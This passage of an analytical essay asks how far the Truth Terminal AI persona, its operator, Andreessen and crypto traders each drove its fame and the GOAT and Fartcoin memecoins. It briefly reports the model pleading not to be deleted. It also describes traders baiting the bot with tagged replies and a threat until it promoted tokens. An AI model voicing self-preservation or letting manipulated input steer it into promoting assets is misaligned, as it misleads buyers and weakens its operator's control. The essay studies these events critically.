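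| Crude teenage voice | One of many voices Llama could imitate | Made it the usual voice | Main source, by his account |
| Pleas not to be deleted | Stories about conscious machines | Chats about self-awareness | He had steered Claude to the subject |

The pleas made the strongest impression on Ayrey. He told Agnew that when he first switched the model on, it spoke the way he speaks, objected to being deleted and claimed to feel sad when he stopped playing with it. It also made remarks so personal that he expected not to sleep for a week. A model trained on chats about self-awareness would produce text about self-aware machines whether or not it wished to survive, and remarks drawn from Ayrey's own chats would affect him more than anyone else. In the same interview, he warned that people who talk to such models are speaking to "a mirror of sorts". His report that the model persuaded him is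 therefore weak evidence that it could persuade a stranger.

The order of events behind the goatse obsession is less clear, because Pirate Wires does not date the request for Minion memes. If Ayrey made the request before the Gospel appeared, he had the joke first and Claude added the theology. If he made it afterwards, he took the joke from Claude and passed it on to Llama through his chats. Either way, the theme reached Truth Terminal only because Ayrey kept it in circulation.

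The model already contains a large part of the operator's work, because Ayrey trained it. If we compare the account only with a human joke writer and credit the whole difference to AI, we mistake the effect of Ayrey's training for the model's own ability.

Ayrey caused the persona's voice, but if his account is true, he did not design it as a novelist would design a foul-mouthed character, and it surprised him. He supplied the material and made the sampling error in his code, and training on the result produced the character.

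### Text, volume and a steady character

The model most clearly contributed original text. Nothing in the record suggests that Ayrey scripted the post about Goatseus Maximus or the ones around it. In IBTimes' *Permissionless Funding* (2024), he said that the account's "tweets are its own", though he filtered them before posting. The model could also produce drafts at any hour and at little cost, so he always had some to filter.

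The model also kept to one character. A chatbot given a role only in its prompt tends to drift out of it in a long exchange. Fine-tuning made the role the model's default, and the software also gave it access to its earlier conversations and posts. From July 2024 followers saw the same obsessions every day, and a joke religion needs that repetition. This consistency doesn't show that the model was clever. Ayrey told Agnew that it talks like a teenage boy but "reasons like a toddler", which doesn't sound like a planner of market manipulation.

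The model's own appeal is clearest in its exchange with Andreessen. According to Burt Helm, a journalist at The Information, the account had only a few dozen followers when Andreessen followed it, apparently out of nowhere. He then chatted, joked with and flattered it, and gave it the money. Fame can't explain his interest, because the account had hardly any. He had its odd posts and its replies to go on.

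Truth Terminal's answers were good. Offered $50,000, it replied that it was willing to make money "only in a way that is aligned with my core goals", among them fart jokes and poetry. A begging bot would have accepted at once. Truth Terminal instead used the vocabulary of AI safety, stayed in character and set terms for a man offering a gift. Ayrey may have chosen the reply from several drafts, but a model still had to write it, and an ordinary assistant model probably would not have.

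Andreessen made the first move, however. The model did not seek out him or any other rich patron. He came looking for amusement, the model held his interest, and his attention then brought in others. Pirate Wires reports that the account had 8,000 followers after its first week. If that week included the negotiations with Andreessen, as the article says, it can't have begun with the launch on 17 June. Much of this early growth probably came after he had noticed the account.

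### Persuasion under controlled conditions

By randomly assigning people to talk with a model or with someone else, experiments can show whether a language model can change what strangers think or do. Truth Terminal's record alone can't show this. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four such experiments from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. They registered their plans in advance and analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

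In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI persuaders were commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They were instructed to persuade by giving information, and none had a famous persona.

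The human opponents ranged from ordinary online workers to debating champions. The "selected laypeople" were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 contestants in a persuasion tournament. Every elite debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

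| Human persuaders | Number | Shift against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI's lead over them comes from a comparison within the second experiment, so it is not exactly comparable with the other rows.

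The AI lost its lead when the researchers held it to the debaters' message length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under the limits, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all groups, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion very closely, and more closely than the number of accurate claims did. The AI seems to have won by making more claims, whether true or false. However, the comparison across groups is a correlation, and the limits changed message length and pace along with the number of claims.

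The fourth experiment is the closest to recruitment, because it involved money. Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and their donations were larger.

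Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants donated.

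These results count against the strongest sceptical view, that language models can't persuade anyone and every apparent case is hype. The AI's messages went out within a second, too fast for an operator to have picked the best of ten drafts. But the researchers chose the goal and the strategy, so the experiments show what a model can do when instructed and don't test whether it would take up a cause unprompted. The models are also much newer and stronger than the Llama model that Ayrey used in 2024.

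### From a paid conversation to public volunteers

Truth Terminal worked under nearly opposite conditions. Participants in the experiments earned about £12 an hour and received individual replies. On X, people can stop reading at any point, and everyone sees the same post. The usual limit of 280 characters leaves room for about 50 words, close to the length at which the AI lost its lead over the debaters. Truth Terminal's posts were also jokes and prophecies with few checkable claims. It may have been persuasive, but the advantage measured in these experiments can't be the reason.

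In public, reach can easily matter more than skill. Suppose one persona has 10,000 readers and persuades 3 in every 1,000 to help it, while another has a million readers but persuades only 1 in every 1,000. The first gains 30 helpers and the second gains 1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues make the same point about mass persuasion, where exposure varies far more than the effect of each exposure. We can therefore infer little about a model's skill from a count of helpers unless we also know how many people saw its posts and how they came to see them.

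Averages can mislead in the other direction too. An experiment of this kind reports the average change across a group, but Truth Terminal needed only one wealthy investor who liked its humour. A post that delighted Marc Andreessen and had no effect on 99,999 other readers would count as a failure in such an experiment, yet it could bring in $50,000. A model that is weak on average might therefore still recruit somebody if enough different people come across it, although the match between joke and reader would then deserve as much credit as the model's ability.

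Giving away part of a £1 bonus that a researcher has just handed over is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up savings or months of work. Participants were giving to a well-known children's charity, whereas a volunteer for an unknown cause has to trust it first and then keep coming back. The donation effect had faded within five months of a single conversation. Truth Terminal's followers constantly saw new posts, which might have kept them interested, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test repeated conversations and list them as future work.

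## What the operator contributed

Andy Ayrey could influence Truth Terminal at every stage from the prompt to the published post. He wrote its prompts, had it generate several candidate texts, and chose which ones to post. He also ran the X account and the wallets, spoke for the project to donors and the press, and changed the filters when he disliked the results. Most of the evidence consists of Ayrey's own statements between July 2024 and March 2025, and they give different impressions of how much he intervened.

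### Prompts and questions

An operator can shape a model's text through the prompt, before there are any outputs to choose from. *Truth Terminal*, the online reconstruction, reproduces a prompt containing an instruction in capital letters to always return to Twitter. That instruction could explain the account's constant posting, which may have looked like a drive to win followers.

Ayrey's questions also set the subject. According to ChainCatcher, Ayrey had asked the model what it would do with $5 million, and it answered with the plans that led Andreessen to call for the account's release. Later in July 2024, Ayrey suggested that the model create two tokens, one called $GOATC for its self-indulgent side and another for its love of nature. The model's reply favored a single token that combined the two. The model had already proposed a token during the talks with Andreessen, but in this account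 the goat-themed name came from Ayrey. He was also considering Solana, the blockchain on which an unknown person launched GOAT three months later. That is weak evidence of a connection, since most memecoin promoters used Solana, and Ayrey has said that neither he nor the model created GOAT.

In October 2024 he described his role as much more hands-off. The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* quotes him as saying that Truth Terminal "writes all of its own tweets" and that he does "not inject messaging into its prompting". The second claim is fair if "messaging" means hidden orders to promote something. But when he asked the model whether it endorsed GOAT, he put the token into its prompt, though he left the answer open.

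Helm writes in The Information that the bot hyped GOAT "unprompted" by Ayrey. This conflicts with the reconstruction's timeline, in which Ayrey's question came twelve minutes before the endorsement. Helm's claim could still be true of many later posts, because by then users were constantly mentioning the coin and the model was reading their messages.

A Blockworks writer noticed that hundreds of people had been promoting tokens to the account and guessed that Ayrey had also nudged the model towards Andreessen. But most of those people arrived after Andreessen first wrote to the account. It had only a few dozen followers then, so the model hardly needed a nudge to answer him.

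### Drafts that nobody else saw

Ayrey told Agnew, "I select branches." A branch is one of the continuations a model can produce from the same text. Ayrey described finding the salient parts, having the model continue from there and working his way down into "branches of novelty". The model writes every word of a post made this way, but Ayrey may choose the post's direction several times before it is finished.

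Other statements suggest lighter supervision. IBTimes reports that in July 2024 Ayrey said he filtered the model's responses before posting "to check for isms and infohazards", presumably meaning racism, sexism and the like, and harmful information. That would be a safety check rather than a search for the funniest line. According to Ettinger, Ayrey said in October that he had deleted only two posts, both showing the goatse image. Ettinger adds that Ayrey was monitoring the account in real time to reinforce its learning.

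Ayrey's two deletions reveal very little about how he selected posts, because the drafts he rejected never appeared on X. ChainCatcher reported in July 2024 that he reviewed the model's posts and released them selectively. In March 2025 he told Pirate Wires that "stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet" was a reason for bringing a specialist in childhood trauma into the project. The unpublished material was therefore probably darker than what the account's followers saw.

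Most of these accounts are compatible. The model wrote the words, Ayrey rejected some of them, and at least some of the time he guided the text branch by branch. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* also reports that he admitted the system was semi-autonomous and often relied on human discretion. IQ.wiki, by contrast, describes an account that generates content without human involvement, which is hard to reconcile with what Ayrey has said about his filter.

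He does not say in any of these statements how many candidates he looked at for a typical post. That number determines how much the published account could differ from the model behind it.

### The mathematics of selection

Let p be the share of a model's outputs that are striking enough to attract attention. If the operator looks at n independent candidates, the chance of finding at least one striking output is:

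P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The term (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n candidates are dull. With p at 2 per cent, P, the chance that at least one is striking, is 18 per cent for ten candidates and 64 per cent for fifty. If an operator published everything, one post in fifty would be striking, while nearly two in three would be if the operator published only the best of every fifty candidates. Followers of these two operators would see very different personas from the same model.

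Selection helps little if the model almost never produces anything good. If only one output in 100,000 is striking, fifty candidates give the operator a 0.05 per cent chance of finding one. Candidates generated from the same prompt also tend to resemble one another, so in practice fifty drafts may amount to far fewer than fifty independent attempts.

We can measure the effect of selection more generally by comparing how probable each text is with and without it. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It takes the ratio of the two probabilities for each text, then averages the natural logarithm of that ratio over the texts that the operator publishes. The unit is the nat. A divergence of zero means that selection changes nothing. If the operator always publishes the best of n candidates, the divergence D obeys:

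D ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

If all possible outputs are ranked by the operator's taste, and u is the share of the model's outputs that rank below a particular text, then selection multiplies that text's probability by n × u^(n − 1). This is because any of the n candidates could be that text, and the other n − 1 must all rank lower. The logarithm of this factor is ln n + (n − 1) × ln u. Among the texts that win, ln u averages −1/n, so the logarithm averages ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is the formula. Ties between texts can only reduce the divergence, so the formula is an upper bound.

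| Candidates per post | Chance of a striking one (p = 2%) | Largest gain in probability for any text | Upper bound on divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | none | 0 |
| 8 | 15% | 8 times | 1.20 |
| 10 | 18% | 10 times | 1.40 |
| 50 | 64% | 50 times | 2.93 |

A divergence of 1.2 nats means that the published texts are, on a geometric average, about 3.3 times as probable as they would be without selection. This modest change supports the view that a curated persona still largely reflects its model. If half of an account's posts mention goatse and the operator chose each from eight independent drafts, the model must have mentioned it in at least 8 per cent of its drafts, so the operator amplified an existing theme rather than creating one.

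But the bound limits changes in probability, not their consequences. An operator might make a one-in-a-thousand reply eight times as likely with little effect on the account's overall style, and that reply might win a $50,000 grant. The bound also applies to each post separately. Over a hundred posts, the total divergence can reach about 120 nats, so the complete feed could be one the model would almost never have produced on its own.

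Choosing branch by branch gives an operator more control over the text than choosing among finished drafts. An operator who builds a post in five steps, picking one of four continuations at each, reads only 20 fragments but can make a particular text up to 4⁵ = 1,024 times as probable. If he instead read 20 finished drafts and published the best, he could make it at most 20 times as probable. The upper bound on the divergence is about 3.2 nats for branching and 2.0 nats for choosing among drafts. Ayrey described the branch-by-branch method to Agnew, though he may not have used it for every post.

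An operator who is free to publish nothing doesn't have to set the number of drafts in advance and can keep generating until he gets what he wants. If he accepts only the best 2 per cent of outputs, he will need an average of 50 drafts per post, every published post will be striking, and the divergence will be ln 50, or about 3.9 nats.

All these figures take the model and the prompt as given, so they leave out how Ayrey trained the model and what he asked it. They also leave out feedback from earlier posts, which the model could read. If Ayrey approved a joke on Monday, similar jokes could become more likely on Tuesday, so he could have influenced Tuesday's post even if he published the first draft.

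### Veto, taste and steering

An operator who selects among a model's drafts may do so to veto unacceptable ones, to choose the best-written one or to steer the persona towards a goal. For example, a tenth of the drafts might preach a joke gospel, and one in a hundred might contain something hateful.

If the operator only vetoes the hateful drafts, each of the others becomes about 1 per cent more likely and the divergence is 0.01 nats. The gospel's share of the posts hardly changes. If he picks the funniest of eight drafts, the account becomes much funnier, but the gospel still makes up a tenth of the posts, provided that gospel drafts are no funnier than the rest. If he picks a gospel draft whenever there is one among the eight, the gospel's share rises to 1 − 0.9^8, or 57 per cent. Readers would then see a persona with a mission that came largely from the operator.

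Ayrey's role affects the claim that Truth Terminal was an AI with a fixed goal that won people over to it. His check for "isms and infohazards" is a veto, which leaves that claim mostly intact, while steering would badly weaken it. His search for "branches of novelty" falls between the two. Novelty is a matter of taste, but he pursued it over several steps, which can take a text far from what the model would otherwise have written.

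A preference for novelty should, if anything, have reduced the number of goatse posts, because the hundredth post about the same joke isn't new. So the repetition probably came mostly from the model's training, unless Ayrey kept finding new twists in the joke. He also chose the training texts, but before he saw any of the posts.

The audience can't easily tell whether an operator is choosing posts he likes or promoting an idea. If the gospel drafts happen to be the funniest, an operator who cares only about humour will publish more of them, and the posts will look like a campaign. Ayrey might have spread the gospel this way without intending to.

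A veto can also matter far more than its tiny divergence suggests. If Ayrey had withheld the endorsement of GOAT, he would have changed only one post out of thousands, but the effect on the token's price might have been huge.

### When every draft promotes a coin

Selection has little effect when the drafts are all similar. Squiffs reports that, soon after GOAT's launch, Ayrey said "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling". Shilling means promoting something one has an interest in. If this was literally true, he couldn't have found a post on another subject however many branches he read. Even if one draft in a hundred had been about something else, he would have had only a 10 per cent chance of finding one among ten drafts and a 39 per cent chance among fifty.

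Ayrey's remark is the best reply to anyone who credits the whole coin craze to his choices, because he apparently had no other text to choose at that moment. It also suggests that the model's interest in coins was robust and did not depend on him picking out one lucky output.

The agreement between branches is weaker evidence that the model wanted to promote coins on its own account. Ayrey next said he would "need to rethink how mentions work". Mentions are users' posts addressed to the account, and the software passed them to the model. If hundreds of people wrote to the account about coins, a program that continues text would naturally write about coins too. In that case, the branches agreed because of the messages the model received, and Ayrey decided which messages those were.

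Ayrey could also choose not to publish any of the branches. Traders constantly pressured the account, and according to Pirate Wires, it once posted about a token because a user had threatened to throw the AI into a bathtub with a microwave. A strict reviewer would probably have stopped that post, so either Ayrey found it funny or he wasn't reviewing everything closely. He eventually built a filter that reduced the model's interactions about crypto. The filter changed what the model was likely to write, which he could not have done by choosing among identical drafts.

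### How the grant reached a wallet

Truth Terminal could ask for bitcoin but needed a person's help to receive it. Anyone who knows a bitcoin address's private key, a secret number, can spend the coins held there. ChainCatcher's July article reports that Ayrey announced a wallet was ready on 9 July, before Andreessen had offered a grant.

In a podcast with his business partner Ben Horowitz, Andreessen said the model imagined it had an external brain connected to the internet, including a bitcoin wallet that did not exist. Ayrey then began building these things for it. This account comes from ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT* (2024), an edited translation of the podcast, so Andreessen's exact words may have been different. Neither this account nor the July article supports the later story that the model posted an address it had made up.

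For the money to arrive, Ayrey had to set up the wallet, keep the key, make the address available and let the account publish it. He later confirmed publicly that the grant had arrived. According to IBTimes, Conor Grogan, a director at the crypto exchange Coinbase, offered to help Truth Terminal generate a wallet securely. Grogan addressed the offer to the persona, though only Ayrey could have accepted it.

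Andreessen says that the payment was in effect to Ayrey, but that he really did negotiate with the bot. Protos concludes more bluntly that a venture capitalist funded a human and that both men played up the robot story for an audience. Andreessen's account supports the first claim, but it is also consistent with the persona being the reason he paid, just as a theatregoer may pay the company because of a character in the play.

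Ayrey also answered doubts about the persona in private. Horowitz says he first suspected that Ayrey was a comic genius writing the posts himself, and messaged Ayrey for a few months to find out whether the bot was real. Andreessen says Ayrey sent him many records of conversations with the model, which convinced him that it did write that way. If Andreessen received them before the grant, Ayrey did much of the persuading himself, by vouching for the model with material the public had not seen.

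The order of events is uncertain because Andreessen's dates are imprecise. He says he discovered the account in late spring, although Ayrey launched it on 17 June. In October he said it had been active for eight or nine months, but it had been active for only four.

Andreessen also mentions that a16z had a programme of small research grants for independent developers experimenting with AI, and Ayrey was one of those developers. Andreessen might therefore have funded Ayrey without any begging by the persona, if he had found the project another way. But he found it through the posts, and he says he considered sending the bot an investment offer before deciding it wasn't a sensible investment.

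Ayrey's help with the wallet was necessary for the grant, but almost any competent operator could have provided it. His training of the model and his contact with the donor are harder to replace, so he deserves more credit for them.

Andreessen says that after the grant, the persona paid Ayrey, its operator, $1,000 to connect it to an image generator so that it could post pictures. Ayrey already controlled the money, received the fee and built the tool. The model may have asked for the tool, but he could have refused or done the work for free. When it proposed spending the grant on a yacht, he told it that $50,000 would not buy one.

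### Who decides about the tokens

After traders began sending memecoins to the persona's wallet, Ayrey said the wallet was "managed by me". According to IQ.wiki, he promised to transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity and not to change its holdings until there was a transparent decision-making process. Ettinger reports that he also planned to let the model see the wallet's balance and act on it. Seeing the balance is much less than being able to spend it, but it would have given the model another subject to post about.

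In January 2025 Ayrey set up a foundation that lets the persona enter into contracts with the help of human custodians. A custodian can follow the model's stated wishes, but somebody still has to decide which outputs count as wishes, because the same prompt can produce a request to plant forests and a request to buy a yacht. Whoever decides has the same power over the money as Ayrey had over the posts.

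One sale shows how much discretion Ayrey kept. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* that Ayrey sold the persona's Fartcoin privately, on condition that the tokens be "held responsibly". Ayrey set that condition himself, as a careful trustee might. Fartcoin was another memecoin inspired by the account's posts, and Pirate Wires gives its January 2025 market capitalisation as $2.4 billion.

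Pirate Wires also reports that the model had repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its memecoin money, and presents this as a sign of a sweeter character. The offers would be a poor basis for a transfer, because Ayrey trained the model, chose what went into its prompts and would have benefited. He seems to have found the offers charming and left the money where it was.

### What Ayrey stood to gain

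On 21 October 2024, traders noticed a spelling mistake in a post and suspected that a human was typing. Hoang (2024), in *GOAT Meme Coin Plummets 50% Amid Doubts Over AI-Driven ‘Terminal of Truths’*, attributes a 50 per cent fall in GOAT's price within a day to this suspicion. The Defiant reports that the price fell nearly 60 per cent, to a low of $0.21, then recovered to $0.39.

Ayrey explained that the model's spelling gets worse the longer it reads X in one session, because it begins to imitate what it has seen. This is plausible for a program that predicts text, but it does not rule out that a person typed the post. He also said that his 1.25 million GOAT were gifts, that he had made no trades and that he was not selling.

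His tokens were worth about $262,500 at the low and about $487,500 after the recovery, a gain of about $225,000 within a short time. Memecoin prices move for many reasons, and he might have lowered the price if he had tried to sell everything. But if Hoang is right about the cause, traders were buying partly because they believed no human was in control, and Ayrey was the main source of information on whether that was true.

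He was open about his conflict of interest. In a statement quoted by IQ.wiki, he said that he "certainly" hoped to benefit from the token, but that trading on his inside knowledge would go against his integrity. Blockworks estimated that his wallet and the persona's together held about 0.3 per cent of all GOAT, whereas a typical memecoin promoter keeps a large part of the supply and sells it to latecomers.

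Ayrey also had a second, legal incentive to stress the model's independence. Protos argues that, as the owner of the assets, he has obligations about truthful advertising and the promotion of investments. A post praising a token he held looks much more like his own advertisement if he chose it than if a machine produced it and he merely failed to stop it. He had this incentive even if he never intended to sell any tokens.

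Andreessen's firm also helped promote the autonomous version of the story. Its podcast page, *Truth Terminal – The AI Bot That Became a Crypto Millionaire*, calls the account an "autonomous chatbot" that generates its content "independently". The page does not mention that Ayrey reviewed the posts or, as the podcast itself reveals, that Andreessen regarded the grant as money for Ayrey.

Because of these incentives, Ayrey's admissions of control deserve more weight than his denials. When he said that he selected branches, managed the wallet and kept some posts back, he was undermining a story he could profit from. His remark about filtering posts is especially useful because he made it in July 2024, three months before GOAT existed. The grant had already given him some stake in how the persona looked, though.

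Even Ayrey's admissions are not completely disinterested. He runs a research lab, Upward Spiral, which wants to train AI models, including Truth Terminal, in values that benefit society. A founder in that business gains from a reputation for creating unusual AI personalities and guiding them well. He therefore has reason to present the model as remarkably independent while also claiming enough influence over it that people would want to hire him. His statements about Truth Terminal are compatible with both portrayals.

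## What the audience contributed

Before Truth Terminal endorsed GOAT, strangers had created the token, bought it and written to the account about it. Ayrey could have withheld the endorsement, but he could not control what traders did with their money. Their trades set GOAT's price, and their messages became part of the text the model read. They also had their own reasons for taking part, which the viral story about an AI winning people over largely left out.

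### How a token starts on pump.fun

GOAT's unknown creator issued the coin on pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a memecoin on the Solana blockchain. A creator chooses a name, a ticker and a picture, and doesn't need permission from whoever came up with the joke. CoinDesk's *Crypto Degens Baited an Experimental AI Bot Into Promoting a Memecoin* (2024) puts the cost at under $2.

Pump.fun then sells the tokens at a price that rises with every purchase. Buyers pay in SOL, Solana's own currency. The pricing rule is a "bonding curve", which *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) gives as:

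y = y′ − k/(x + x′)

Here x is the amount of SOL buyers have paid in, y is the number of tokens they have received, and x′ and y′ are fixed starting values whose product is k. The price of the next token is (x + x′)²/k, so if buyers pay in enough to double x + x′, the price quadruples.

The table applies this rule to a supply of one billion tokens, assuming starting values of 30 SOL and 1,073 million tokens, a SOL price of $140, and no fees.

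| SOL paid in | Dollars paid in | Tokens sold (millions) | Market capitalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 0 | $3,900 |
| 10 | $1,400 | 268 | $7,000 |
| 30 | $4,200 | 537 | $15,700 |
| 85 | $11,900 | 793 | $57,500 |

The starting figure is close to the $4,000 that Squiffs reports for GOAT at its launch. A token "graduates" when it reaches a certain market capitalisation. Kamat (2026), in *Auditing Collector-Generated Graduation Labels on Pump.fun*, describes graduation as a move to an automated market maker, a pool of tokens and currency that anyone can trade against. *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (2026) gives a median of about 4.4 minutes and 457 trades for a successful token to graduate.

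In the last row of the table, the market capitalisation is almost five times what buyers have paid in, because it values every token at the latest price. Likewise, when GOAT's market capitalisation passed $1 billion, buyers had paid in less than that, and Truth Terminal had not raised $1 billion.

The curve also explains why holders advertise. In the example, the first person to spend 1 SOL gets about 35 million tokens, worth about 14 SOL at the price in the last row. If this person sells, the profit comes from what later buyers paid. Every holder therefore gains from finding more buyers and has a reason to spread the joke behind the token, even if nobody asks them to.

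### Why traders send tokens to a famous wallet

Anyone can look up the contents of a Solana wallet. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* compares Truth Terminal's wallet to a billboard, because people who checked it would see the names of the tokens that others had sent. Less than two weeks after GOAT's launch, the wallet held more than 300 different tokens, most of them with no real value. The senders also hoped for a post from the account, which would be better publicity than a place in the wallet.

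A made-up example shows why such a gift is cheap. A trader holds 50 million of a token's one billion units, and the token has a market capitalisation of $10,000. He sends 10 million units, worth $100 on paper, to the persona's wallet and keeps 40 million, worth $400. If the account mentions the token and its market capitalisation rises to $1 million, his remaining units are worth $40,000. On average, the gift pays for itself if it raises the chance of a mention by just over a quarter of a percentage point. He would have to sell before the price fell, and his own sales would push it down, but even a small fraction of $40,000 would cover the gift.

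One trade in October 2024 shows how quickly a trader could profit from a mention. Users repeatedly brought up RUSSELL, a memecoin named after a dog belonging to Coinbase's founder, until the account mentioned it too. CoinDesk's *As 'Sentient Memecoins' Become Latest Crypto Fad, GOAT Surges to $800M* (2024) reproduces a trader's timeline. A wallet made a large purchase of RUSSELL at 01:33:49, the account mentioned the token at 01:35:21, and the wallet sold at 01:36:53. The price rose by more than 500 per cent, then lost the entire gain. At least one wallet made a few thousand dollars. The buyer may have had inside knowledge, been one of the users baiting the bot, or been lucky.

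*Truth Terminal a reconstruction of events* cites RUSSELL as proof that an AI can move markets, though it gives a rise of only 30 per cent and an earlier date. The post evidently moved RUSSELL's price. But the same account mentioned both GOAT and RUSSELL in the same month, and only GOAT kept rising for weeks. GOAT had many posts supporting it, a connection to the account's joke religion and a large group of holders who kept promoting it.

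The audience could act even without a new post. Blockworks reports that enthusiasts searched the old conversations between the two Claudes and found an outline for a token called SCOOP, in which a character named Tim was to hold half the supply. Somebody issued the token and sent the requested share to Truth Terminal's wallet, where it was briefly worth over $7 million on paper. The idea came from a model, but people had to find it among thousands of conversations, decide to treat it as a plan and carry it out.

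### The prices of GOAT and Fartcoin

The figures for GOAT come from news reports and two price-tracking pages, CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus price* and CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus*. Fortune (2024) reported on the token in December, when it was already "old news".

| Date | Market capitalisation of GOAT | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2024, at launch | about $4,000 | Squiffs |
| 11 October, before the account promoted it | just over $1.8 million | CoinDesk |
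| Soon after the endorsement | $19 million | Squiffs |
| 16 October | $300 million | CoinDesk |
| 21 October, after a sharp fall and partial recovery | $413 million | The Defiant |
| 24 October | nearly $800 million | CoinDesk |
| 17 November, at its peak | about $1.36 billion | CoinMarketCap |
| 19 December | $510 million | Fortune |
| April 2026 | $18.9 million | CoinMarketCap |
| Late August 2026 | $14.1 million | CoinGecko |

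The November figure is the peak price of $1.36 multiplied by the supply of about one billion tokens. A $100 investment in GOAT on 16 October 2024 would have been worth about $5 by late August 2026.

GOAT's value had already risen about 450-fold, from $4,000, before the account began promoting the token. It then rose roughly another 167-fold by 16 October. Nearly all of the rise in dollars came after the endorsement, but the first traders bought before it. The persona may still have contributed to the early rise, because the token took its name from one of the account's posts. It also takes very little money to multiply the value of a token that starts so low.

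Fartcoin rose higher and held its value better. Fortune writes that an AI chatbot thought of the idea and an unidentified person launched the token through pump.fun, also in October 2024. By 19 December its market capitalisation had passed $1 billion. According to CoinMarketCap's *Fartcoin price*, it peaked on 19 January 2025 at $2.61 per token, or about $2.6 billion in total, slightly more than the figure in Pirate Wires. Its market capitalisation was $209 million in June 2026 and, according to The Block, $131.8 million in early August.

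Fartcoin's price peaked the day before Donald Trump's second inauguration, just after he had launched his own memecoin. People were rushing to buy memecoins in general, so a joke that a model had made three months earlier does not explain the whole price.

### The loop between traders and posts

The pitches that Blockworks noticed had been reaching the account for months before the endorsement. On 10 October the account said it would keep writing about Goatseus Maximus "until I manifest it into existence". Several users replied with the new token's address and the words "Manifestation complete". Holders then kept tagging the account in their posts, and the model soon began writing about the token.

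CoinDesk writes that the bot absorbed these tags into its training data. More likely, the software placed them in the prompt, which changed what the model wrote without changing the model. This would also be much faster, since a reply could influence the next post within minutes. The posts about tokens reached thousands of followers. Some of them bought tokens, which gave them a reason to send replies of their own.

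We can calculate when such a loop keeps itself going by supposing that each post about a token draws *a* replies about tokens, and that each reply leads on average to *b* further posts about them. One post then leads to *R* = *a* × *b* new ones. If *R* is below 1, the subject dies out after about 1/(1 − *R*) posts in total. With 200 replies per post and *b* at 0.004, *R* is 0.8 and one post grows into about five. If a price rise attracts more traders and replies rise to 300 per post, *R* becomes 1.2, and each round is larger than the one before until the account posts about nothing else.

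These numbers are invented, but the account does seem to have reached that last stage when Ayrey complained that every branch was promoting coins. If his later filter hid half of 300 replies per post from the model, R would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, and one post would lead to only about 2.5 in total. The traders determined a, while the model and Ayrey's software determined b. If either number had been zero, there would have been no loop, so it makes little sense to ask which side produced it alone.

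The crowd could also search for messages that worked, much as Ayrey could search for posts he liked. If a message has a one in 1,000 chance of making the model mention a token, a trader who sends it once will almost certainly fail. But if 1,000 people each send a different message with the same chance, there is a 63 per cent probability that at least one will succeed. Pirate Wires reports that a threat to throw the AI into a bathtub with a microwave got it to mention a token. That threat was probably one of a great many attempts, and we remember it because it worked.

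Ayrey complained in a statement quoted by The Defiant that few people understood "how audience capture shapes agentic behaviour". Audience capture usually means that performers drift towards whatever their followers reward. A language model can drift this way without a desire for approval, because its followers write part of its prompt. Ayrey told Agnew that it was strange to watch a market where "you find novelty, tokenize it, and speculate on it". The model supplied the novelty, but traders were already in the business of turning novelty into tokens.

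### Andreessen as an amplifier

Marc Andreessen was also part of the audience, although he had far more reach than anyone else in it. Helm writes that Andreessen's posts drew attention to Truth Terminal, which had only a few dozen followers before he found it. If someone without a public following had sent the same $50,000, the project would have had the same budget but far fewer readers.

Andreessen's grant made news, and the story stayed useful to traders long afterwards. In October, CoinDesk found them describing GOAT as the first memecoin with both venture capital backing and an AI's endorsement. This was misleading, because Andreessen's money had gone to the project and not into the token. Even so, the story of the grant, more than the money itself, gave people a reason to choose GOAT over other coins.

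On 22 October, Andreessen's firm released a podcast about the bot. The podcast's page, *Truth Terminal*, claims that the grant sparked the bot's ambition to launch a token. But in Squiffs' account, the model pitched the token to Andreessen while they were still negotiating. GOAT's market capitalisation almost doubled between 21 and 24 October, but the price was also recovering from a crash and the press was covering the story widely, so the podcast's effect is impossible to isolate.

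Andreessen gave the money and the publicity for different reasons. The $50,000 may count as recruitment if the model's jokes persuaded him to give it. His posts cost him nothing, but they probably did more to grow the persona's audience than anything the model wrote that month.

### The tokens that failed

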